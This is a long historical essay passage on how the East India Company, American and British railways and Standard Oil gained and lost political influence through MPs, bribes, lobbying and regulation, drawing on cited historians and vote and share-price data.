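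The creditors were getting more each year than the state had managed to take from the entire company after 1767. Burke accused ministers of repaying an election debt, since 11 of the 14 members of the Arcot group who won seats between April and July 1784 had stood as Pitt's supporters. Philips finds the evidence consistent with a bargain, though it includes no written promise. There were private meetings, and the creditors' agent wrote to Pitt proposing the same division of the debts that the Board later adopted. The Arcot group had only about a dozen men, but they shared one precise demand and got more from ministers than 60 men who agreed on little.

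Public anger over India led to new laws but not to any punishment for the leading men. Clive had to defend himself in the Commons for three days in 1773. Burke led the impeachment of Hastings, whose trial for misrule and corruption opened in 1788 and ended in 1795 with his acquittal on every charge. According to Roy, the failure of the trial ended the portrayal of nabobs as villains.

### The company's MPs

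Bogart tabulates Philips's lists of East India MPs and their political positions. He includes Company servants who had returned from India as well as men from the City of London and the shipping interest.

| Date | Prime minister | Company MPs | Share of the Commons | Siding with the government | Siding with the opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1784 | Pitt | 57 | 10% | 63% | 25% |
| August 1790 | Pitt | 69 | 12% | 51% | 36% |
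| August 1802 | Addington | 93 | 14% | 40% | 32% |
| April 1805 | Pitt | 101 | 15% | 37% | 34% |
| April 1812 | Perceval | 89 | 14% | 57% | 38% |
| June 1813 | Liverpool | 87 | 13% | 28% | 31% |
| August 1818 | Liverpool | 62 | 9% | 66% | 21% |

These MPs made up a tenth to a seventh of the House, enough to worry a government with a thin majority. Philips argues that the directors' power rose and fell with the number of these MPs. By his count, that number peaked at 103 in October 1806, at the end of the four years in which the directors won most of their disputes with the Board. The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from one company over fifty years. The company's standing may also have drawn ambitious men into Parliament, which would make the number of MPs partly a result of its power.

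The company won its next charter renewal fairly easily. In 1792 Liverpool merchants and Manchester manufacturers lobbied to open the export trade to India, since the Manchester firms wanted a cheaper way to ship cotton cloth there. Dundas had some sympathy, but war with France looked likely and the government needed the company to defend India. Under the Charter Act of 1793 the company kept its monopoly for another twenty years but had to reserve at least 3,000 tons of shipping a year for British manufactures. It also agreed to repay its debts to the government at £500,000 a year once it had paid its shareholders a 10% dividend, but most of the debts stayed unpaid.

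### How the company lost India's trade in 1813

Only Parliament could grant a trade monopoly, a principle that *The Government of India*, a digest of the statutes, traces to the 1690s. The company therefore needed another Act to keep its monopoly when the term ran out. Serious talks began in late 1811. By March 1812 the company's two chairmen had privately accepted that anyone in Britain would be allowed to export to India, assuming that imports from India would still have to come through London.

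The war with Napoleon and a quarrel with the United States had cut off many of Liverpool's markets, and its merchants were among the first to hear that imports would stay in London. They formed a committee, brought delegates from other towns to London, and set up an office in Pall Mall. More than 130 petitions against the monopoly reached Parliament, and over 30 pamphlets attacking the company appeared in 1812–13. The company's defenders replied to every pamphlet the delegates sponsored, but they could not give a good reason why Americans could trade with India and British merchants could not. London's merchants had also wanted open trade, but they sided with the company once the provincial ports threatened to take a share of the imports.

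Kumagai (2008), in *The Lobbying Activities of Provincial Mercantile and Manufacturing Interests*, studied the campaigns in Glasgow, Liverpool and Manchester. He found that the lobbyists were well organised, had powerful friends in Parliament, and influenced the decision despite being outsiders to the London elite. He found no evidence that London's merchants helped them in 1812–13.

Bogart also points to chance. In May 1812 an assassin killed the prime minister, Spencer Perceval. Lord Liverpool succeeded him, and an election in October changed the make-up of the governing side. The company had 89 MPs before the murder and 87 afterwards, but the share who sided with the government fell from 57% to 28%. Between the end of May 1812 and March 1813 the company's share price fell by 6.4% relative to the Bank of England's. When the Commons voted on opening the trade, the company's side got 43 votes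 and lost by 88. Sweny Toone, one of the directors, wrote that he "had no idea we stood on such weak ground."

The murder probably mattered less than Bogart suggests. Philips reports that on 9 May Perceval saw the provincial delegates and promised to open both exports and imports to the main British ports. He was killed two days later, so the government had already decided against the company when it lost its allies. The company's share price rose at first after the murder, because the minister it was negotiating with, Lord Buckinghamshire, was hostile and seemed likely to resign.

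The fall from 57% to 28% is also hard to interpret. Philips classified MPs largely by how they voted, and some may have turned against the government because it was about to end the monopoly. MPs with connections to India did not necessarily support the company. Philips infers from the vote that the Indian interest had not supported it. A retired official had much less to lose from open trade than a shipowner who chartered vessels to the company.

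The company's money troubles did it more harm. On 9 April 1812 the directors chose a committee to negotiate the new charter, and the same day the chairmen had to ask the government for a £2.5m loan.

The Treasury, meanwhile, had less reason to protect the Indian monopoly. Annual customs duties on the company's non-tea goods, which came mainly from India, fell from about £711,000 in 1790 to £135,000 in 1810. Total state revenue nearly quadrupled over the same period, helped by the new income tax, and these duties' share of it fell from 4.0% to 0.2%. Duties on tea, which came from China, rose from 1.9% to 4.5% of revenue, and Parliament let the company keep its China monopoly.

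That fits Bogart's view that the government opened the trade it no longer needed to tax through a monopolist. Philips gives a more direct reason why the China trade stayed closed. Buckinghamshire had suggested opening it as well, but he changed his mind after hearing from George Staunton, who had worked for the company in Canton, that the Chinese authorities would resist any change. He also saw evidence that profits from China paid for the company's dividends and its running costs in London.

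The petitions and the customs figures together best explain the outcome. The lobby of 1792 had wanted much the same thing but got only 3,000 tons of shipping. By 1813 northern industry was larger, the Indian duties had shrunk to almost nothing, and Britain had taken the French bases in the Indian Ocean, so it had less need of the company for defence. Because the privilege was expiring, rival interests had a fixed date on which to press their case, and ministers could end the monopoly by declining to renew it, whereas they would have had to revoke a perpetual one.

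### From trader to administrator

The China monopoly lasted until the next charter renewal. In 1829–30 Parliament received 257 petitions against it, almost double the number in 1812–13. The company had made more than £1m a year from China since 1814, and used some of it to cover the Indian government's deficits, which averaged about £2.9m a year in the five years to 1829. Ministers therefore ordered spending cuts in India, so that they could open the China trade without having to cover the deficits themselves.

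The company put up little resistance. The number of East India MPs fell from 62 after the 1830 election to 45 after the 1832 election, the first since the Reform Act had abolished many of the small boroughs where seats were for sale. Shareholders accepted the ministers' offer of a guaranteed 10½% dividend, charged to the revenues of India. When a director presented the company's petition to the Commons, half of the members present walked out.

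The Charter Act of 1833 closed the company's trading business but left it governing India for another twenty years. The company's rule was durable by the second test, since it outlasted the monopolies and the trading profits. Party politics was much of the reason. Whoever governed India would have thousands of jobs to give away, and neither party wanted the other to control them. Charles Grant, the minister in charge of the bill, said that avoiding a fight over patronage was one of the cabinet's strongest reasons for keeping the company.

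By this time the directors still had jobs to hand out but little power. In 1833 the Court of King's Bench ordered them to send India a despatch they had tried to cancel, about a British firm's claims on an Indian prince. Henry Tucker, a director, said they would become "a screen interposed between the Government and the British people". The basic system of 1784 lasted until 1858 (Philips, *The East India Company "Interest" and the English Government, 1783-4*, 1937).

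### What Indians could not do

All the people who cut back the company's power between 1767 and 1833 were British, and most of them wanted something for themselves. The merchants who won the India trade in 1813 then used their influence to raise British duties on Indian cotton and silk, and to stop India from imposing similar duties on British goods. Indian manufacturers had no MPs to object. Philips thinks that machine-made cloth would have hurt Indian weavers anyway, and that the duties made the harm worse.

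Indians could not vote in British elections, so they could not remove a minister or a director. In the early 1830s Joseph Hume, a Radical MP who had made his fortune in India, proposed that Calcutta should elect four MPs, and Bombay, Madras and Ceylon two each, but the Commons ignored him. Shareholders of any nationality or religion could attend the company's meetings, but a vote in a ballot required £1,000 of stock, and the meetings took place in London.

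Indians also had no say when the company's term expired and the 1833 Act charged British shareholders' dividends to Indian taxes. They could not easily refuse to pay, because the army funded by those taxes would have forced them to.

The company depended on Indian farmers to pay the land tax and on Indian soldiers, who made up most of its army. But Indians had no vote and no courts that could overrule the company's government, so the only way they could use that dependence was to rebel. In 1857 Indian soldiers in the company's Bengal army did so, and the revolt spread across much of northern India. British forces crushed it, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown, still without giving Indians a vote in choosing it.

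## Railroads in the United States, 1862 to the 1920s

Unlike the East India companies, which received monopolies from their governments, the companies that built the first railroad to California received land and credit. The railroad's promoters made fortunes from the construction before the trains had carried much freight. Congress passed the Pacific Railroad Act in 1862, during the Civil War. It assigned the Union Pacific to build west from the Missouri River and the Central Pacific to build east from Sacramento. The historian Richard White explains in Thompson's interview *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself* (2025) that the government's original aim was to keep California in the Union.

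Railroads became the country's first big businesses. By the 1870s the Pennsylvania Railroad employed more than 55,000 workers and was the largest private enterprise in the world, according to a textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Railroads*. In 1890 all American railroads together took in about $1bn, roughly 7% of GDP, though comparing revenue with GDP overstates their share of the economy.

### Public land and public credit

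The 1862 Act gave each company 6,400 acres of federal land beside the track for every mile it finished. The government also lent the company bonds to sell for cash, worth $16,000 a mile on the plains, $32,000 between the mountain ranges and $48,000 in the mountains. Few private investors joined in, so in 1864 Congress doubled the land grant. It also let each company sell its own bonds up to the amount of the government loan, and gave the buyers of those bonds priority over the government for repayment.

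The Central Pacific's promoters counted on public money from the start. In 1860 their engineer, Theodore Judah, claimed in a circular that the subsidies in a bill then before Congress would pay for grading the entire line, leaving private investors to pay only for rails, trains and similar items. Daggett (1922), in *Chapters on the History of the Southern Pacific*, describes how San Francisco's capitalists turned Judah down, telling him that nobody could build the line without an act of Congress and that even with one it would take ten or twenty years. In Sacramento some people offered him a barrel of flour or a sack of potatoes. Four Sacramento merchants, Collis P. Huntington, Leland Stanford, Charles Crocker and Mark Hopkins, became his backers. Stanford became governor of California in 1862 while he was president of the company, and he signed laws that gave it state aid.

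The land grants were worth less at first than their size suggests. The Central Pacific received about 8 million acres, and the land it had sold by the end of 1882 brought an average of $4.85 an acre. White says much of the land in Nevada and Utah was nearly impossible to sell because settlers there had nothing to produce. The companies instead used the land as security for more loans.

### Crédit Mobilier

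Thomas Durant, who led the Union Pacific, did not want to wait decades for traffic. According to American Heritage's *Credit Mobilier*, he planned to "grab a wad from the construction fees" and get out.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Credit Mobilier Investigation* (1873) describes how Union Pacific investors steered construction work to a company they controlled. By 1864 some of them had taken over a Pennsylvania company called Crédit Mobilier of America. That September the railroad hired a man named Hoxie to build the first 100 miles west of Omaha, and he immediately passed the contract to Crédit Mobilier, as everyone involved had expected. Nobody else had bid for the work, according to EBSCO. PBS reports that the line out of Omaha took a wide bend that added nine unnecessary miles, and that the builders were paid for those too.

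The early contracts earned little, but on 16 August 1867 the Union Pacific agreed to pay Oakes Ames $47m for 667 miles of track, at between $42,000 and $96,000 a mile. Ames was a Massachusetts congressman who had invested in both the Union Pacific and Crédit Mobilier. He transferred the contract to seven trustees, who were to divide the profit among Crédit Mobilier's shareholders. All the large shareholders in the Union Pacific also owned Crédit Mobilier shares, so they stood to profit from the railroad's payments.

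The railroad's owners had a legal reason to set the construction price high. Congress had let the railroad sell first-mortgage bonds only to pay for construction, so the owners could not issue the bonds and keep the cash. But if the railroad owed an inflated price for construction, it needed to issue every bond the law allowed, and the builders could divide the excess among themselves as profit. The House committee thought this was as much a fraud on the government as pocketing the bond money directly.

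Estimates of the profit vary because the Union Pacific paid largely in its own shares and bonds. Spatial History Project's *Railroaded*, the online notes to White's book of that name, gives three. Crédit Mobilier's bookkeepers put the cost at $50.7m and the profit at $42.8m, but they counted every share and bond at face value. Discounting the securities cuts the profit to $11.9m. The third estimate is more than $20m. It assumes that the government's bonds and the first-mortgage bonds covered the cost of the road, and counts the remaining securities as profit, with the shares marked down by 70%. Investors never had more than about $10m in the venture at one time, so even the lowest estimate means they more than doubled their money.

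### Cheap shares for congressmen

In December 1867 Ames went to Washington for the new session of Congress and offered Crédit Mobilier shares to members of both houses. He charged them the face value of $100 a share plus interest since July. Existing shareholders privately thought the shares were worth at least twice that, and by February three or four times that. If a member had no cash, Ames would hold the shares for him and let the dividends pay for them.

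William Kelley of Pennsylvania took ten shares this way, at a price of $1,047 including interest. In January 1868 the company paid a dividend of 80% in Union Pacific bonds, which Ames sold at 97% of face value for $776. In June it paid 60% in cash, or $600. Ames kept $1,047 of the $1,376 to cover the shares and gave Kelley, who had paid nothing, a cheque for the remaining $329. James Garfield, who became president in 1881, received an identical cheque.

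Ames was afraid that Congress would take something back from the Union Pacific, and he was not seeking a new law. He told members that the railroad already had everything it needed from Congress, and the committee thought he believed it. That December, Cadwallader Washburn of Wisconsin introduced a bill to regulate the railroad's rates, and Ames referred to "Washburn's move" in his letters. He wrote that he would place the shares "where it will do most good to us", and that he had found "no difficulty in getting men to look after their own property". Most of the members he chose already favoured the railroad, and the shares gave them a reason to stay alert to threats against it.

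The company paid little for this protection. It set aside 343 shares for Ames to distribute. If the shares were worth four times their face value, he gave away about $103,000, less than 1% of the lowest estimate of the profit.

The case against James Brooks, a New York Democrat, was more serious. The president had appointed him to the Union Pacific's board to look after the government's interests, and the law barred such directors from owning the railroad's stock. Brooks obtained 150 Crédit Mobilier shares in his son-in-law's name. He got the last 50 at face value, though he had no right to them. One investor swore that Brooks had promised to "take care of the democratic side" of the House, which Brooks denied.

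The scandal broke in 1872, when newspapers published Ames's letters. The House committee recommended expelling Ames and Brooks. It cleared the other sitting members it investigated, saying they had not known why Ames was selling and it could find no effect on their official conduct. The House only censured the two men, and both died within three months. American Heritage's *It Was Bad Last Time Too* calls the investigation a whitewash of almost everyone except Ames. The committee's account of the money is strong evidence because much of it rests on share records and cheques, but its verdict on motives is weaker because congressmen were judging their colleagues. It is also hard to know whether the shares changed any votes, since Ames gave them mostly to people who agreed with him.

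### Poor railroads, rich promoters

White argues that many of the western lines were bad businesses from the beginning. Eastern railroad executives calculated early on that there was too little traffic to pay for a line to the Pacific. The companies borrowed against their equipment, track, land and eventually their future profits. Because investors were doubtful, a company might get only $75 or $80 for a $100 bond, so its debts grew faster than its cash. The promoters still did well, because they took their profit from construction and subsidies and left the debts to the railroad's bondholders and stockholders. Stanford admitted that Central Pacific stock with a face value of $54m had gone to the partners' own construction company and was almost all profit.

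Federal accounts from an 1887 inquiry, excerpted in *Pacific Railway Commission Hearings*, cover six Union Pacific branches in and around Utah. Four fell short of their fixed charges by a total of $509,000, while the other two made a combined profit of $114,000. These figures do not show that the whole system lost money, because a branch can be worth running at a loss if it brings traffic to the main line.

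The economic historian Robert Fogel viewed the Union Pacific's main line more favourably. He estimated that it returned about 11.6% a year on its cost in the 1870s, and that the country gained much more than that through cheaper transport. An Independent Institute review of White's book says that White sometimes confuses subsidies, which move money from one group to another, with losses to society, but accepts that investors wasted capital, for example on parallel lines. So the promoters clearly grew rich from railroads with disappointing financial returns, but it is much less clear that the country would have been better off without the railroads.

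The promoters also failed to keep all the public money. By 1894 the two Pacific companies owed the government about $178m in principal and interest, according to Cannon's *Speech Before the Committee on Pacific Railroads* (1894). Huntington lobbied Congress for a long postponement. William Randolph Hearst's *San Francisco Examiner* campaigned against this, and the House rejected it in January 1897. The investors who bought the bankrupt Union Pacific that year paid off most of its debt to the government. The Central Pacific paid $58.8m over ten years under an 1899 agreement.

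### Friends, passes and newspapers

Railroad owners traded favours with people they called "friends", including politicians, bankers and businessmen. According to *The Inside Track*, The American Scholar's review of White's book, some members of Congress took cash, but bribes more often came as railroad shares, which rose in value when officials made decisions that favoured the railroads.

Much of this lobbying was directed at other railroads. In the 1870s Thomas Scott of the Pennsylvania Railroad wanted federal subsidies for a southern line, the Texas and Pacific. Huntington and his partners, who by then also owned the Southern Pacific, wanted to stop him. A hostile pamphlet, *How Members of Congress Are Bribed*, argued that Scott's line would have weakened the Southern Pacific's control of California's trade. In January 1876 Huntington wrote to his associate David Colton that he believed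 $200,000 would get his own bill through Congress, but that the bill was not worth that much to him. Scott never got his subsidies.

White's lecture *Corporations, Corruption, and the Modern Lobby* (2009) traces modern lobbying, in which companies use politics to compete with each other, to the contest between Scott and Huntington. The contest also makes the effect of bribery harder to measure, because a senator who dealt with both sides may appear independent of both. The historian David Rothman took Senator Gordon as evidence that bribery achieved little, since Gordon accepted money from Scott but voted against him. White points out in a note published by Stanford University that Gordon was also negotiating for favours from Huntington.

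The railroads also tried to influence the officials who investigated or judged them. Congress set up the U.S. Pacific Railway Commission in 1887 to find out, among other things, whether the companies had paid to influence legislation. According to another of White's notes at Stanford University, one commissioner, David Littler, arranged to help the Union Pacific in Washington once the report was out. Supreme Court Justice Stephen Field had accepted favours from Huntington and his partners, but he became more cautious and reacted angrily when Huntington tried to influence a ruling.

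The cheapest favour a railroad could give was a free pass. One more passenger on a train that was already running cost the railroad almost nothing, but a pass saved a legislator, judge or editor who travelled often a good deal of money. Railroads also paid annual retainers to lawyers in the towns along their lines. A retained lawyer could not easily take a case against the company, and many of these lawyers became legislators or judges.

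Railroad owners could buy favorable newspaper coverage. The *Sacramento Union* was one of the fiercest critics of Huntington and his partners until 1875, when they gained control of it and merged it with a paper that supported them. Fremont Older, who edited the *San Francisco Bulletin*, later admitted that the Southern Pacific had paid his paper $125 a month, and later $375.

### The Southern Pacific in California

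In California, one company used all these methods. Its four partners controlled most of the state's track by the 1880s. In 1879, voters adopted a new constitution that created an elected railroad commission with the power to set rates. The first three commissioners, who served from 1880 to 1883, left most rates alone, and a legislative inquiry accused two of them of corruption. The third, George Stoneman, won the governorship in 1882 by campaigning against the railroad. He called a special session of the legislature in 1884 to tighten control of the company, but the session accomplished little.

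The company's influence had passed two of the tests of durable dominance by surviving the election of an opponent and blocking rules that most voters seem to have wanted. From the 1890s William Herrin, the company's chief lawyer, ran its political operation. He worked with both parties and focused on the conventions where delegates chose candidates. Abe Ruef, the boss of San Francisco, later said that Herrin had paid him $14,000 for his delegates' support at the Republican convention of 1906.

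In 1895, San Francisco's merchants raised money for a line through the San Joaquin Valley to compete with the company's, and rates there fell. Within a few years they sold it to the Santa Fe, another large railroad. The merchants then had a second railroad to bargain with, but Herrin kept control of the conventions.

### The Granger laws and the Supreme Court

In the Midwest, farmers and small-town merchants got results sooner. In the early 1870s, Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin set maximum railroad rates or created commissions to do so. People called these laws the Granger laws because many of the farmers belonged to the Grange, a social and educational society. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that farmers often had the upper hand over the railroads in the long fight over regulation.

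The railroads challenged the laws in court and lost. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois limit on what Chicago's grain warehouses could charge, reasoning that a business the public depends on must accept public control. It upheld the railroad laws on the same day. By then the railroads had already won repeals of the rate laws in Minnesota (1875) and Wisconsin (1876), and Iowa repealed its law in 1878. The economic depression after 1873 helped them, since people in areas without railroads feared that rate limits would scare away investors. The National Archives describes the state commissions as ineffective, incompetent and in some cases corrupt.

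Railroads caused particular anger by charging more for some shorter trips than for longer ones. The Wabash railroad charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry goods from Peoria, Illinois, to New York, but 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer. Several railroads competed for Peoria's trade, while Gilman's shippers had little choice. Illinois had banned the practice, but in the *Wabash* case of 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not regulate shipments that crossed state lines, which took most long-distance traffic out of the states' reach.

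### The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887

Congress had been arguing about a federal railroad law since the 1870s. John Reagan, a Texas Democrat, led the campaign in the House, which passed his bill by about two to one in January 1885. The Senate preferred a weaker bill. State legislatures chose senators until 1913, so a railroad with influence in enough legislatures also had influence in the Senate.

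Reagan wanted fixed rules that shippers could enforce in ordinary courts. Senator Shelby Cullom of Illinois wanted a commission with room to use its judgement, and the railroads also preferred a commission. After *Wabash*, the two houses reached a compromise. The Act created the five-member Interstate Commerce Commission and required rates to be reasonable. It banned rebates, the secret discounts that railroads gave to favoured shippers such as Standard Oil. It also banned pools, in which competing railroads shared traffic or revenue to keep prices up. The short-haul clause barred a railroad from charging more for a short trip than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction, if conditions were substantially similar. The House passed the Act by 219 votes to 41.

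If the railroads blocked a law that a majority wanted, they did so for less than a decade. They may not have had even that much power, because Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, found no stable coalition for regulation in the House before 1884.

### Whom the Act served

In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the railroads wanted federal regulation. In his view, their pools kept collapsing because members cheated, and a federal commission could keep prices steady while protecting the railroads from hostile states. Rates on the competitive long routes did rise and become steadier after 1887. Kolko's defenders can also cite Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer and future attorney general. In 1892 he advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the Commission, because it satisfied the public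 demand for supervision while doing the railroads little harm.

The traditional view is that the Act protected shippers, and rates on short routes did fall. In *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987) argue that this view and the opposing one, that the Act served the railroads, are each partly right. They start with a railroad that has a monopoly on a short route and competitors on a long one. The short-haul clause forces it to bring the two prices together by cutting the short-haul price, raising the long-haul price or both. If it were the only railroad to raise its long-haul price, it would lose customers to its competitors. But the clause binds them too, so they all carry less long-haul freight and the price rises for everyone. Shippers pay less on short routes and more on long ones. The railroads earn less on short routes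 but more on long ones, so their total profit can rise even if they never agree on prices.

Gilligan and colleagues tested this on share prices from 1884 to 1888. They measured how far railroad and coal shares beat the returns expected from market conditions, first in the two months around *Wabash* and then in two months of early 1887, when the Commission was starting work. Coal companies, which shipped over short routes, gained 15.8% in total. Southern railroads gained 13.1% and the lines between Chicago and the Atlantic 11.0%, while Iowa's railroads gained only 2.3%. By a rough calculation, the nation's railroads became $461m more valuable. If Kolko's theory were right, the railroads with the weakest pools should have gained most, since they most needed help to fix prices. The study found no such pattern. Gains were larger where railroads already earned high returns, a sign of monopoly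 on short routes.

But *Wabash* also freed the railroads from state laws, so their shares might have risen then even if nobody expected a federal law. In the published version of the study, Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1990) reported that the Commission's early rulings on the short-haul clause took back some of the railroads' gains. This weakens their explanation, because the way it happened did not fit the idea that the clause was central to early regulation.

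*Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* (1989) argues that short-haul shippers and railroads each had enough strength in one house of Congress to demand a share of the benefits of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. Poole and Rosenthal tested this account against the votes and found a conflict between regions.

| Region | For Reagan's bill over Cullom's, July 1886 | For the final Act, January 1887 |
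|---|---|---|
| New England | 5% | 50% |
| Middle Atlantic | 18% | 75% |
| Far West (fewer than ten votes) | 0% | 93% |
| Iowa, Kansas, Minnesota, Missouri, Nebraska | 56% | 87% |
| Ohio, Indiana, Illinois, Michigan, Wisconsin | 70% | 91% |
| Border states | 94% | 90% |
| Former Confederacy | 93% | 91% |

Reagan's bill beat Cullom's by 134 to 104. The former Confederate states backed it by 57 to 4, and it would have lost without them. Southerners had their own reasons to want lower rates, which would move money from North to South. Northern investors controlled more and more of the South's railroads, and according to Kolko the South had the only pool that worked.

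Poole and Rosenthal then compared two ways of predicting each member's vote. One used local economic facts, such as the value of farmland and the railroads' returns. The other used the member's general position, estimated from all his recorded votes, which could run to about 900 in a typical career. On the three closest votes, the economic facts correctly predicted 73–81% of members' votes and the general position 91–94%. Always guessing the winning side would have been right about 55% of the time. They got similar results when they estimated positions from other votes in the same Congress.

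The test doesn't rule out economic motives. A member's general position may itself reflect his region's interests, as Poole and Rosenthal acknowledge, and their economic data covered whole states, not districts. But the votes are strong evidence against the idea that the railroads got the law they wanted. New England, whose members voted almost unanimously against Reagan's bill, had many of the investors who owned the railroads. The strongest support came from a region with few of these investors. Some railroads probably gained from the final wording, but other people had forced the law onto the agenda.

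### Weakened in court, strengthened by Congress

The Commission soon lost most of its power in the courts. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never authorized it to set railroad rates, as it had been doing. The Court also ruled that year that competition at the far end of a line could justify charging more for the shorter trip, which removed most of the force of the short-haul clause. Railroads won 15 of the 16 Commission cases that reached the Supreme Court between 1887 and 1905.

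The depression of the 1890s bankrupted many railroads, and bankers, above all J. P. Morgan, reorganised them into larger groups that competed less. The Elkins Act of 1903 strengthened the ban on rebates, which suited the railroads because rebates cost them money. By late 1904 critics were complaining that the Act had made price-fixing easier and had not lowered rates, according to the dwkcommentaries blog post *Federal Regulation of the Railroads in U.S. President Theodore Roosevelt's Second Term*.

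After winning the 1904 election by a landslide, President Theodore Roosevelt made railroad rates his priority. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the Commission set a maximum rate after a shipper complained, and a railroad that objected had to go to court to stop it. The Act also banned most free passes. It passed the House by 346 to 7 and the Senate by 71 to 3. In 1910 Congress restored the short-haul rule and let the Commission suspend rate increases before they took effect. The Commission then rejected the general increases that the railroads requested that year, even though their costs were rising, which suggests that the railroads had not captured it.

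### California's election of 1910

California's reformers first attacked the party conventions that Herrin managed. In 1907 a group of Republicans formed the Lincoln-Roosevelt League, and in 1909 the legislature passed a law that let voters choose party candidates in primary elections. Railroads could no longer secure a nomination by paying a boss for a block of convention delegates, because tens of thousands of voters now made the choice.

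Hiram Johnson, who had helped prosecute Ruef, ran for governor in 1910 on a promise to kick the Southern Pacific out of politics. He toured the state by car and won the primary and the general election. In 1911 the legislature gave the state's railroad commission real power over rates. That October voters approved the initiative, which lets citizens put laws on the ballot, and the recall, which lets them remove officials.

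Stoneman had made much the same attack on the railroad 28 years earlier and failed. Since then, there had been three changes. Candidates were chosen by primary, a federal law was already limiting rates and passes, and the San Francisco trials had shown the public in detail how companies bought officials. Electoral backlash worked once reformers had changed the rules for choosing candidates.

### British railways

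British railways had far more direct representation in the legislature than American railroads did. At the peak, in the second half of the nineteenth century, more than 100 railway directors sat in the House of Commons. Even so, Parliament regulated rates earlier and more strictly than Congress did. Each company needed its own Act of Parliament to buy land and build its line, and these Acts set maximum charges. An Act of 1844 required cheap third-class trains on new lines.

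Parliament revised the maximum railway rates in the early 1890s. When the new limits took effect in January 1893, the companies raised many of their charges to the maximum. Merchants, manufacturers and farmers protested, and in 1894 Parliament made the companies justify any increase above their 1892 charges. In practice this froze many rates for nearly two decades. Railway directors who sat in Parliament could do little to protect the companies, because the traders who paid the freight bills were also well represented there, just as the East India MPs had faced organised rivals in the House.

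### Trucks and cars

There were too few motor vehicles to explain the railroads' political defeats between 1906 and 1911. Americans had registered about 8,000 vehicles in 1900 and fewer than half a million in 1910. The total passed 9 million in 1920 and reached almost 27 million in 1930. Rail passengers fell from about 1.27 billion in 1920 to about 700 million in 1930.

Freight shifted to trucks more slowly. The railroads carried more freight, measured in ton-miles, in 1929 than in 1920, and trucks first took the short trips and the more valuable goods. The short trips were often on routes where a farmer or shopkeeper had depended on a single railroad, so trucks cut into the railroads' monopoly profits first.

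Law and elections account for most of the railroads' loss of political power, because the Commission had been holding down rates for more than ten years before trucks and cars became serious competitors. That competition did more to make the loss permanent. Once shippers could use trucks, the railroads could no longer earn the monopoly profits that had made political influence so valuable to them.

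Meanwhile, Congress had begun to worry about whether the railroads would survive. The government ran them during and just after the First World War, and the Transportation Act of 1920 then required the Commission to set rates that would give them a fair return. The Act also allowed pooling with the Commission's approval. In 1935 Congress put interstate trucking under the same Commission, as the railroads had urged. The evidence that the Commission served the railroads is much better for these years than for 1887, but by then it was protecting a declining industry. American Heritage's *RIP ICC* notes that the Commission closed only at the end of 1995, decades after the railroads lost the monopoly that Congress had created it to control.

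## Standard Oil and the American oil producers, 1870–1975

John D. Rockefeller incorporated the Standard Oil Company in Cleveland in January 1870. At the time, it refined less than 4% of the country's oil and had more than 250 competitors, according to EBSCO. By the early 1880s, he and his partners controlled about 90% of refining, helped by secret railroad rebates that Congress did not ban until 1887.

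Oil was still a small industry, selling mostly kerosene for lamps. Williamson, Andreano and Menezes (1966), in *The American Petroleum Industry*, estimated the value of its whole output, from crude production to retail sales, at 1.25% of net national product in 1879 and 2.58% in 1914.

### How Standard Oil took over refining

In late 1871 the main oil-carrying railroads and a few large refiners, including Rockefeller, devised a scheme called the South Improvement Company. *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?* (Crane, 2012) illustrates it with a nominal rate of $2.00 a barrel. A member would get back 50 cents on each barrel it shipped, plus 50 cents on each barrel an independent refiner shipped, a payment known as a drawback. A member that shipped as much as its rivals would therefore pay a net $1.00 a barrel while they paid $2.00. In return, the members would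 split their shipments among the railroads in agreed proportions.

The scheme collapsed in 1872 before it operated. By then, according to the government's charges as summarised in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Co. v. United States* (1911), Standard Oil had bought all but three or four of Cleveland's 35 or 40 refineries. The company later argued that a contract could not have frightened anyone into selling if it never took effect, and that some of the sales came before anyone had signed it. Crane replies that the terms were settled by late 1871, and that rumours of them convinced the independents that they were finished.

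Standard Oil did save the railroads money. Executives of the Lake Shore Railroad said that sixty cars of oil a day would let them run trains carrying only oil, cutting the round trip to New York from thirty days to ten and the investment in cars from $900,000 to $300,000. Crane accepts that such savings justified some of the discount, but finds no evidence that the rebates were equal to the savings. Rockefeller also worked to stop the railroads from giving independents similar discounts, which he would not have needed to do if Standard Oil had earned its discounts through efficiency alone.

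Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, offer an explanation for both facts. The railroads wanted to fix prices but could not trust each other. Standard Oil policed the agreement by moving its shipments from railroads that carried more than their share to those that carried less. In return, the railroads helped it buy refineries and keep out new ones. The economist William Shughart, in the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* (2025), defends the company by pointing out that railroads commonly gave rebates to large shippers. That is a good defence of the rebates, but a refund on a competitor's oil is much harder to explain as a reward for efficiency.

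### What the company spent on politics

In January 1884 the Ohio legislature elected Henry Payne to the US Senate. His son Oliver, Standard Oil's treasurer, ran the campaign with other company men from a hotel in Columbus. Nobody had mentioned Henry Payne as a candidate before the legislature met, and the Democratic members had been told to support one of two other men. *The Standard Oil Company and Politics*, a chapter from Ida Tarbell's 1904 history of the company, repeats a rumour that Oliver Payne said the election had cost him $100,000. Ohio's next legislature examined 55 witnesses. It told the Senate that the testimony did not prove bribery but deserved an inquiry, and the Senate voted 44 to 17 against holding one. Tarbell, who was hostile to the company, concedes that nobody ever proved it had contributed any money.

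Standard Oil's methods are clearer in Pennsylvania. In 1887 crude oil producers there backed a bill to halve the pipeline charge, from 20 cents a barrel to 10, and to cut storage fees. They were selling oil at about 71 cents a barrel, and by one estimate lost about 6% on what they spent in 1886. The trust paid a 10% dividend that year on $70m of capital. The company sent its best lawyer to the state capital, used three local newspapers that it subsidised, and hired a member of the legislature to organise the opposition. The bill failed, but Tarbell thought it was a terrible one, with several charges set below cost, so its defeat is weak evidence of the company's power.

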